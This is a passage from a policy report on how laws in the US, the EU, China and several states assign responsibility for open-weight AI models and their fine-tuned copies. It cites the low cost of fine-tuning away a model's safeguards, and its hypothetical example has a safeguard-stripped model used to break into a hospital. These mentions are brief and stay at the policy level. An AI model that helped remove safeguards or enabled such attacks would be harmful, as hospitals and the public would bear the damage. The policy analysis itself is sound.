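Holding the programmer responsible seems fairest, since the programmer removed the safeguards on purpose. But the programmer may be anonymous or live abroad, and probably couldn't pay for the damage to a hospital. The programmer also contributed little, since the model learned to find security flaws during the developer's training run and the fine-tuning only made that ability available to anyone who asked.

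The hosting site is easy to find and can take down the altered copy. But it can't realistically test every model users upload, and if it were liable for all of them, it would probably delete a lot of legitimate security research. Requiring the site to act once someone reports a dangerous file would be more reasonable.

The software company chose this version of the model, connected it to other systems and decided who could use it. A business that runs its own copy also takes over patching, monitoring and responding to incidents, as ComplexDiscovery points out, so it is often the last party able to notice misuse. But a small company may not know that an earlier fine-tune weakened the model. If the criminal had downloaded the altered copy directly, there would be no such company to hold responsible.

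### Modified copies in California's SB 1047

California came close to settling some of this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing power to train, and to their "derivatives". Whether a model counted as a new covered model or a derivative determined who had the developer's duties.

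| What someone does with a covered model | Status of the result | Who has the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged | Derivative | Original developer |
| Changes it without fine-tuning, for example by giving it new tools | Derivative | Original developer |
| Combines it with other software | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million | Derivative | Original developer |
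| Fine-tunes it with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, at a cost above $10 million | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row looks like a drafting mistake. An earlier version of the bill had no cost condition, so every copy fine-tuned below the compute threshold was a derivative. The final version added "exceeds ten million dollars" to both fine-tuning definitions. Read literally, the final version left out the cheap fine-tunes that people use to remove safeguards, unless the copy counted as a derivative for another reason, such as being combined with other software. A court might still have treated these copies as derivatives, because the bill required judges to interpret it liberally. The developer's testing procedure also had to cover "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include any fine-tuning and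 the removal of safeguards.

Before training a covered model, its developer would have had to write a safety protocol and take reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harms included a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, so the break-in at a single hospital would probably not have counted. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care that harm done by derivatives could be traced to those derivatives. It could not have released the model if the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

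The state attorney general could have sued a developer for violating the bill and sought damages. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. A developer couldn't have used its licence to avoid liability, because the bill would have voided any contract that made people take on that liability in exchange for using the model.

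### The open-source objections and the replies

Critics said the bill would force developers to build a "kill switch" into models they no longer controlled. Wiener denied this in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), a July 1 letter to two large startup investors, writing that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. One of the investors, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), correctly replied in August that the bill's wording didn't support this. The duty applied only to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it applied to covered models whether or not the developer still controlled them. The version that passed at the end of August limited the duty to covered models and derivatives the developer controlled, so a developer would have had to be able to shut down its own service but not someone else's copy.

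Andreessen Horowitz was less accurate about who would have to comply. It argued that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, because derivatives had no minimum size. But the duties fell on a "developer", and a person who made a small change was not one. Instead, the original developer had to plan for what such people might do. Andreessen Horowitz also warned that at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But that threshold applied only to compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and Llama's total training compute was well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

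Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had a better objection, which concerned the bill's testing requirement. When they wrote their letter, the bill required tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. They thought this would be difficult or impossible to certify honestly, especially for derivatives. Legislators then replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the new standard, a court would have compared the developer's precautions with those of similar companies, and a disaster would not by itself have proved a violation.

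The legislature's staff shared some of these doubts. A June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), supported the bill and dismissed the kill-switch fear. But it questioned whether a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after fine-tuning with nearly a third as much compute as the original training. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with the 13 trillion used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures. The committee's remedy was to let a state body revise the thresholds from 2027, as evidence accumulated about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

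Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener's general reply to critics was that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law (the law on compensation for harm), and that the bill added a narrower duty that only the attorney general could enforce. Andreessen Horowitz answered that tort law applies to software makers less often than Wiener suggested, because their contracts with users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is a fair point about customers, but it doesn't apply to victims who have no contract with the developer, such as a hospital attacked by a stranger.

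### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and gave two main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones were just as dangerous. He also objected that its standards did not depend on how people used a model, so a large system doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

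The veto message doesn't mention open source or modified copies, so the veto didn't decide whether developers should be responsible for them. Both of its reasons are still relevant. If a model's size doesn't indicate how dangerous it is, a threshold based on fine-tuning compute has the same weakness as one based on training compute. If the setting where a model is used matters most, the business that deploys the copy should bear more responsibility. But that would not help with the harms SB 1047 was about, because someone planning a biological attack may need only a private copy, not one deployed in a hospital or a bank.

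Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a state law might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but doesn't specify when modifying a model makes someone its provider. Under the AI Office's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most advanced models. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

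A modifier whose change exceeds the threshold mostly has to document the change and the data used for it, not the whole model. If the original carried systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties to assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines' reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider should foresee smaller changes and include them in its own risk assessment.

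Under the guidelines, if a developer uploads a model to a repository that someone else runs, the provider is the developer, not the repository. A business that builds a model into its product can become the provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the business sells the product there anyway. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it.

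The European Commission says in its guidelines that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### The threshold in numbers

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, its training compute was:

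6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens, a fairly large dataset for the purpose:

6 × 405 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is roughly 5,000 times less than the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the one-third rule depends on whether the modifier used a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Llama, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same dataset.

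The costs below assume, as before, that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Tokens used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B | Compute (FLOP) | Fraction of the EU threshold | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | One 26-millionth | $1 |
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | One 5,000th | $5,000 |
| 5.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | At the threshold | $26 million |

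The smallest job would still be very cheap, but in practice it would cost more than a dollar because the modifier has to rent enough chips to hold the model and spend time loading it.

Some modifiers won't know or be able to estimate how much compute the original model took. For them, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Llama, this threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the billion-token job would still fall short by a factor of about 1,400.

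SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was 30% of the minimum for a covered model, so for the smallest covered models it was close to the European one. Because the threshold was fixed, it would have been only 3% of the compute used to train a 10²⁷ FLOP model, making it easier for someone modifying a very large model to take over the developer's duties. The bill would have given no one duties for Llama, however much somebody fine-tuned it, because the original was not a covered model.

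### When cheap changes remove safeguards

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion and calls the rule forward-looking. The rule works well for deciding who should describe a heavily retrained model and its data, but it is a poor way to find the people who make models more dangerous, because removing safeguards takes so little compute. The House committees estimated the cost of removing most of the refusals from a Z.AI model at $4,400, which is close to the cost of the billion-token job.

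Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama on a billion tokens of medical notes uses the same amount of compute as someone who fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of hacking material. A threshold low enough to cover the hacking model would also cover the hospital's, along with those of thousands of other businesses and researchers who have done nothing risky.

The guidelines' underlying test suits the problem better than the numerical threshold does. Removing a model's refusals could significantly change its systemic risk even if it took only an afternoon, and the Commission says it will look at each case individually. But it has also told businesses that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, so it would have to explain why a change at one 5,000th of the threshold was an exception. The provider's duties would also suit the programmer in the hospital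 example poorly. Someone who posts an altered model anonymously is unlikely to file documentation, and may fall outside the Act if the upload isn't part of a commercial activity.

A workable rule would probably treat three kinds of change differently. The original developer should be responsible for cheap changes it could have anticipated, because it decides whether to release the model and can run worst-case tests of those changes. A company that retrains a model at great expense has in effect made a new one and should test it. When someone strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, responsibility shouldn't depend on how much compute they used, but could depend on what they knew and intended. The rule would need an exception for legitimate work, since security researchers also remove refusals, and it shouldn't punish a business that weakened a model's safeguards by accident.

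This leaves the original developer with more responsibility than many supporters of open weights would like, but less than Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face feared. The developer would have to show that it had tried the obvious attacks on the model before publishing it, but would not have to guarantee the behaviour of every copy.

### Responsibility according to control

Many supporters of open weights would instead make each party responsible for what it controls. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es by the founder of the open-source website system Drupal, applies this to each stage. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. The repository controls what it tells users about a model's origin and which checks it runs on files. The company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval.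 The user is responsible for deliberate misuse.

He compares this to road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. No single rule prevents every accident, but each applies to someone who could have prevented some of them. In the hospital example, the software company might be held responsible for letting its tool attack systems that the customer didn't own, regardless of what the developer had done earlier.

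When responsibility is divided, each party can blame the others, and the hospital may have to sue all of them to recover its losses. A more serious problem is that a developer gives up control by publishing. If its responsibility shrank along with its control, it would have fewer duties for an open model than for the same model behind an API, although the open one is harder to contain. Control should therefore be judged at the moment of release, when the developer still had all of it. Drupal's founder accepts something close to this. He would let a government block a release if clear evidence showed that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

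### California's recent amendments

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, also argues that duties should follow what a party knows and controls, and cites a law that legislators rewrote on that basis. California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), passed in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily. A volunteer Linux distribution may have no user accounts, and the law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code.

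A later bill, AB 1856, made two changes:

- The law applies to complete consumer applications and operating systems, and no longer to the software components inside them.
- An "operating system provider" does not include anyone who distributes the software under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

Colorado took a similar approach in its age law. These laws cover children's online safety, not dangerous AI models, but they show that a legislature can exempt people who lack control while keeping the rule.

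A dispute over California's AI Transparency Act bears more directly on modified copies. The Act, which took effect in August 2026, is meant to make AI-generated content identifiable, and it relies partly on providers revoking the licences of users who disable the identification feature. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that public authorities can sue a licensee who keeps using a system after losing the licence. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for amendments because open-source licences are meant to be permanent and irrevocable. A template letter from the Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* accuses the companies of deliberately misunderstanding those licences. SB 1000, a bill to rewrite the Act, was awaiting a vote in the Assembly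 that August.

Even if a provider can revoke an open licence, the user keeps the file, so revocation works only against people whom the authorities can identify and take to court. The age law was easier to fix because legislators could exempt Linux volunteers and still reach most children through Apple and Microsoft. If someone runs a dangerous model privately, there may be no downstream company to take over the duty.

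## How current laws and pending bills treat open weights

In early December 2026, a developer could publish the weights of a frontier model in the EU, the US or China without a licence. The EU comes closest to a rule on release, because it requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them whether or not the weights are open. US federal policy relies on voluntary participation, three states have disclosure laws, and China mostly regulates the public services that companies build on a model. Several bills in Congress would let the US government stop a release.

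| Regime | Who it covers | Before release | Treatment of open weights | Powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation; for the largest models, also evaluation and risk reduction | Free and open-source models escape some paperwork, unless they carry systemic risk | Demand information, evaluate, fine, require withdrawal |
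| US Executive Order 14409 | Frontier developers that volunteer | Optional review of up to 30 days | US companies' open-weight models reportedly exempt | None created by the order |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a report on the model | No exemption | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety plans | No exemption | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
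| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing for services that could sway public opinion | Publishing weights is not in itself a public service | Order changes or suspend the service |

### The EU's relief for open-source models

The AI Act's main requirements for developers of general-purpose models are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

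The Act does not require developers of free and open-source models to document the model, give information to businesses or appoint a representative. Anyone can already inspect such a model, so these duties would add less. Developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for this relief. The licence has to let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer has to publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Under the AI Office's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it adds restrictions once a user reaches a certain size. Meta's 700-million-user limit would therefore disqualify Llama 3.2. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify either,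 since it requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

The relief ends when a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. Once a model is classified as carrying systemic risk, its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

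By the estimates given earlier, the presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B. The dense K2-Horizon model falls below the threshold and could receive the relief if its licence qualifies.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give two reasons for ending the relief there. First, a model's transparency is not a sufficient reason to excuse it from safety duties. Second, the necessary measures may be harder to put in place after an open release, so the Commission needs to know about the model beforehand. The second reason is close to Amodei's argument for testing before release, but the Act's requirement is milder. A developer has to evaluate its model but can publish it without waiting for the Commission to agree with the result.

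The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet hold many existing open models to the full rules. Open weights make testing easier, because the Commission's experts can download a model and test it without the developer's cooperation. Fines are less effective against a laboratory that gives its model away and has no office in Europe than against a company with European revenue.

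### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

The Trump administration moved away from President Biden's emphasis on managing AI risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's approach as an effort to win the AI race, particularly against China, by removing regulation it considers burdensome. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, keeps that approach but adds a government safety review of up to 30 days for frontier models that developers volunteer. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

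Thirty days is a long delay by the standards of recent releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, and Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. A developer that wants to release sooner can skip the review, though Conner's description of the process as de facto licensing suggests that a large American company might hesitate to do so.

In August the administration completed a framework for the reviews. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models made by US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

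Because the text is secret, the reasons for the exemption must partly be inferred. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had promoted open models as a way to spread American technology abroad, and treated the choice between open and closed release as the developer's decision. Exempting American open models fits that policy. It also spares small developers a process designed for companies with government affairs departments.

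The exemption for open models is hard to defend as a safety measure. The review would give officials an early look at closed models but not at open ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A company that feared an unfavourable review could also avoid it by publishing its model's weights. And because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether the exemption has a capability limit, or whether officials would still ask to see an open model near the frontier.

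### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as filling a void left by Congress. The law requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm and focuses on transparency and risk management.

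SB 53 requires covered developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, and to tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and include their risk assessments in the report. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

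The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. On the assumptions used earlier, the chip time for a training run of that size would cost about $210 million.

An open-weight developer covered by SB 53 could comply with the law and still release a dangerous model. If the developer's own framework allowed the risk and the developer described it honestly in its report, the attorney general would have no violation to act on. The public would have a warning, and having to publish one may deter a company that cares about its reputation or fears a lawsuit.

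The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

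Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws that a federal statute could override.

### Chinese rules on services and weights

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It must also deal with illegal content, retrain the model where necessary and report to regulators. The rules expressly exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

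China's rules require DeepSeek to get clearance for its own chatbot but impose no equivalent process for posting the same model's weights on Hugging Face. Another Chinese company that builds a public chatbot from those weights has to go through the assessment. Technical guidance from 2024 also called for such companies to build only on models already registered with the authorities, which gave officials some indirect influence over which weights Chinese businesses used.

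This arrangement suits a government concerned mainly with what its citizens read. It does little to stop foreigners from downloading a Chinese model for hacking, or people in China from running one privately. Beijing probably has more control than the formal rules give it, since a Chinese laboratory would find it hard to refuse an official's request to keep a model private. The export restrictions that China has reportedly considered would turn this informal influence over releases into a formal rule.

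### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the US House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have produced the most developed proposal, the Great American AI Act. They published it as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, days after Trump's order. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state laws, and Claude Mythos's hacking ability helped persuade Trahan.

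On July 23 they introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into three tiers. The financial thresholds apply to the combined total for the previous three years.

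| Tier | Financial threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, register with the Commerce Department |
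| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it. A company that has already sold access to a model may also have to publish a new report before releasing the weights, because the bill lists that release as an example of a "substantial modification". DeepSeek's December policy makes the same distinction between a hosted service and an open release.

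However, a developer can publish the report at the same time as the weights. The report must describe risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A small developer that trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model while spending under $1 billion in three years might therefore have to publish little more than its contact details and the model's languages and intended uses.

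The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them, so the department could not bring smaller models under the law as training became more efficient. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it could leave dangerous models outside the law if laboratories learn to build them with less compute.

The definition of catastrophic risk contains a version of the marginal-risk test. It covers help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer might argue that its model adds no catastrophic risk because a rival's open model already gives the same help. Another clause weakens that argument. It excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from a rival's model would not count as publicly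 available. A regulator or court would have to decide whether each dangerous open release makes the next one easier to justify.

The bill is unclear about whether it covers people who modify open models. Its compute count includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Suppose a programmer spends $5,000 fine-tuning an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The resulting model is over the threshold, so the programmer might count as a frontier developer and face a possible penalty of $1 million a day for failing to publish a report. The more natural reading is that the bill covers only someone who supplied the compute, and Congress could make this clear by adding one sentence.

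### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found that it posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

An order could apply to "particular means or channels of access", so the Secretary could let a company sell a model through its own service but forbid it to publish the weights. Anthropic's framework does not include this power over first releases.

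The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts no more than 45 days.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.
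4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Apart from constitutional claims, the courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export order like the one against Fable would be unenforceable if officials had issued it on that ground.

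An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Under the bill, however, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and other people who know about the order and act together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who downloaded the weights earlier and fine-tunes them alone would not be bound. The provision on modified models mainly stops a developer from evading an order by publishing a slightly altered version. A hosting site that kept the developer's own page online after receiving notice might well be acting with the developer, but an independent mirror probably wouldn't be.

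The model in the earlier example, which turned out a month after release to be able to break into water utilities, used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That puts it outside the FRONTIER Act altogether, although the EU would presume that it carried systemic risk. If the company had used ten times as much compute, it would have been a large frontier developer under the Act. Its spending of $2 billion a year would still be below the top tier, so it would not need a licensed verifier.

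On April 1 the Secretary could order the company to take the weights down immediately, though people who downloaded them in March would keep their copies. The company could then cite a clause requiring the Secretary to lift an order if lifting it would create no imminent catastrophic risk. It could argue that restoring its official download would change nothing when dozens of mirrors carry the same file, and this argument would be stronger the more widely the model had spread.

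The Secretary could have prevented all this with an order in February, but might not have known one was needed. Every three months, large developers must send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which could provide a warning. Otherwise, the first notice might be the report published with the weights on March 1. Requiring that report 30 days before an open release would give the Secretary time to use the emergency power, without making the developer get approval.

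Even with better notice, officials would still need a way to judge what they receive. Khan made a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, whose main requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the work of developing such methods to the verifiers, who would propose their own benchmarks and methods when they applied for a licence. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily reach different answers. A company could therefore cite wider access and competition as benefits of publishing weights.

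### State laws and Anthropic's alternative

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers over third-party audits, incident reporting and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. That would displace most of what SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 require. States could still apply laws that don't single out AI developers, such as negligence law, so a victim could sue the developer of an open model. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, while the July bill sets no end date.

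Trahan had already faced considerable pushback over the three-year version. The Institute for Law & AI commentary called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that its effect on state laws would make it harmful overall as written. The trade between state and federal rules may be less lopsided for open weights, because the federal bill would let officials stop a release and no state law in force does.

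Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October after a leak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. This criticism is surprising because Anthropic's chief executive had asked in June for a power to block or reverse unsafe releases. It is also relevant to how much weight Congress should give companies' public proposals when those companies are lobbying in private.

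### The Senate negotiations

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would place a broader duty on developers. Stan (2026) summarises Reuters' account of the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

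Senators had not published a text by mid-September, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz, who had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, said the talks dealt with biological and nuclear threats.

Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough for the bill to cover. All three mainly sell closed models, so the negotiators may not have considered open release much, but the bill's terms could still affect it a great deal. If developers must design a model to prevent catastrophic risks, a court might ask whether publishing weights with safeguards that users can remove was a reasonable design choice.

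### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service, they followed it with a discussion draft on December 2. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, and the other two are Democrats. (The name is confusing, because a separate SAFE AI Act that a senator introduced in July would bar federal agencies from using certain AI models.)

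Critics say the draft would require developers to get permission before publishing weights and would make them liable for versions that other people fine-tune later. If so, it would be the strictest of the recent proposals for open-weight developers. Under a permission rule, a developer can't release the weights if the government doesn't respond, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the release go ahead.

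The sponsors' own account of the plan sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". If every release already needed approval, officials would not need that authority to stop a new model, though they could still use it against one they had approved by mistake. Maloy added that companies should show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Either a licence or a duty to finish and publish tests would satisfy that.

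The sponsors made this case before the draft appeared, so it answers the criticism only indirectly, and it does not mention open weights or modified copies. The critics are right about permission if a developer that has completed every required step must still wait for the government to act before publishing. The draft would then create a licence, whatever the sponsors call it. If the developer may publish when the government does nothing, the draft instead creates a duty to prepare, along with a government power to stop a release in an emergency.

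The criticism about fine-tuned versions also covers two quite different rules. A law might require the original developer to test for foreseeable changes, as SB 1047 would have done, or it might make the developer pay for damage caused by any modified copy. Open-weight developers could accept the first rule far more easily than the second.

The sponsors disagree with Obernolte and Trahan over state regulation. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so California or New York could add stricter rules. A developer selling a closed service might have to adapt to several sets of requirements. An open-weight developer has less room to adapt because it can't easily publish a model everywhere except California, so the strictest state could effectively set the rule for the whole country.

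### Other bills and the end of the congressional session

The clearest proposal for a licence, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, predates all of these. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains that developers could not deploy an advanced system until it met federal safety criteria. The Department of Energy would test each system by examining its training data and weights and trying to break its safeguards. The department would also use the results to help shape later regulation, and U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says the programme is meant to give Congress evidence for decisions about oversight. The bill would give open-weight developers a clear rule, since they could not publish a model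 until it passed.

At the other end of the range, the bill that was advancing in September would promote American open models by supporting them and publicising Chinese risks. Congress could pass it together with any of the others, though subsidising open releases through one law while restricting them through another would create some tension.

| Proposal | Stage reached | Would a developer have to wait for approval? | Power to stop a release | Effect on state laws |
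|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Yes | Refusal of approval | Not a main feature |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | No; the frontier rules went into the FRONTIER Act | See the FRONTIER Act | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | No | Emergency orders | Overrides them on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
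| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | In negotiation, no text by mid-September 2026 | Not settled | Yes, with a court challenge | Overrides them |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Disputed | Emergency authority | Lets states go further |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their draft a month before that date and were still asking for comments, so they probably plan to introduce it in the next Congress.

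## Whether US courts would allow a licence to publish weights

Developers would almost certainly challenge in court a law that required permission to publish weights, and the bills that would let officials stop a release could face similar lawsuits. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, but whether weights count as speech is unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still called the question unclear in late October.

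### Prior restraint and levels of scrutiny

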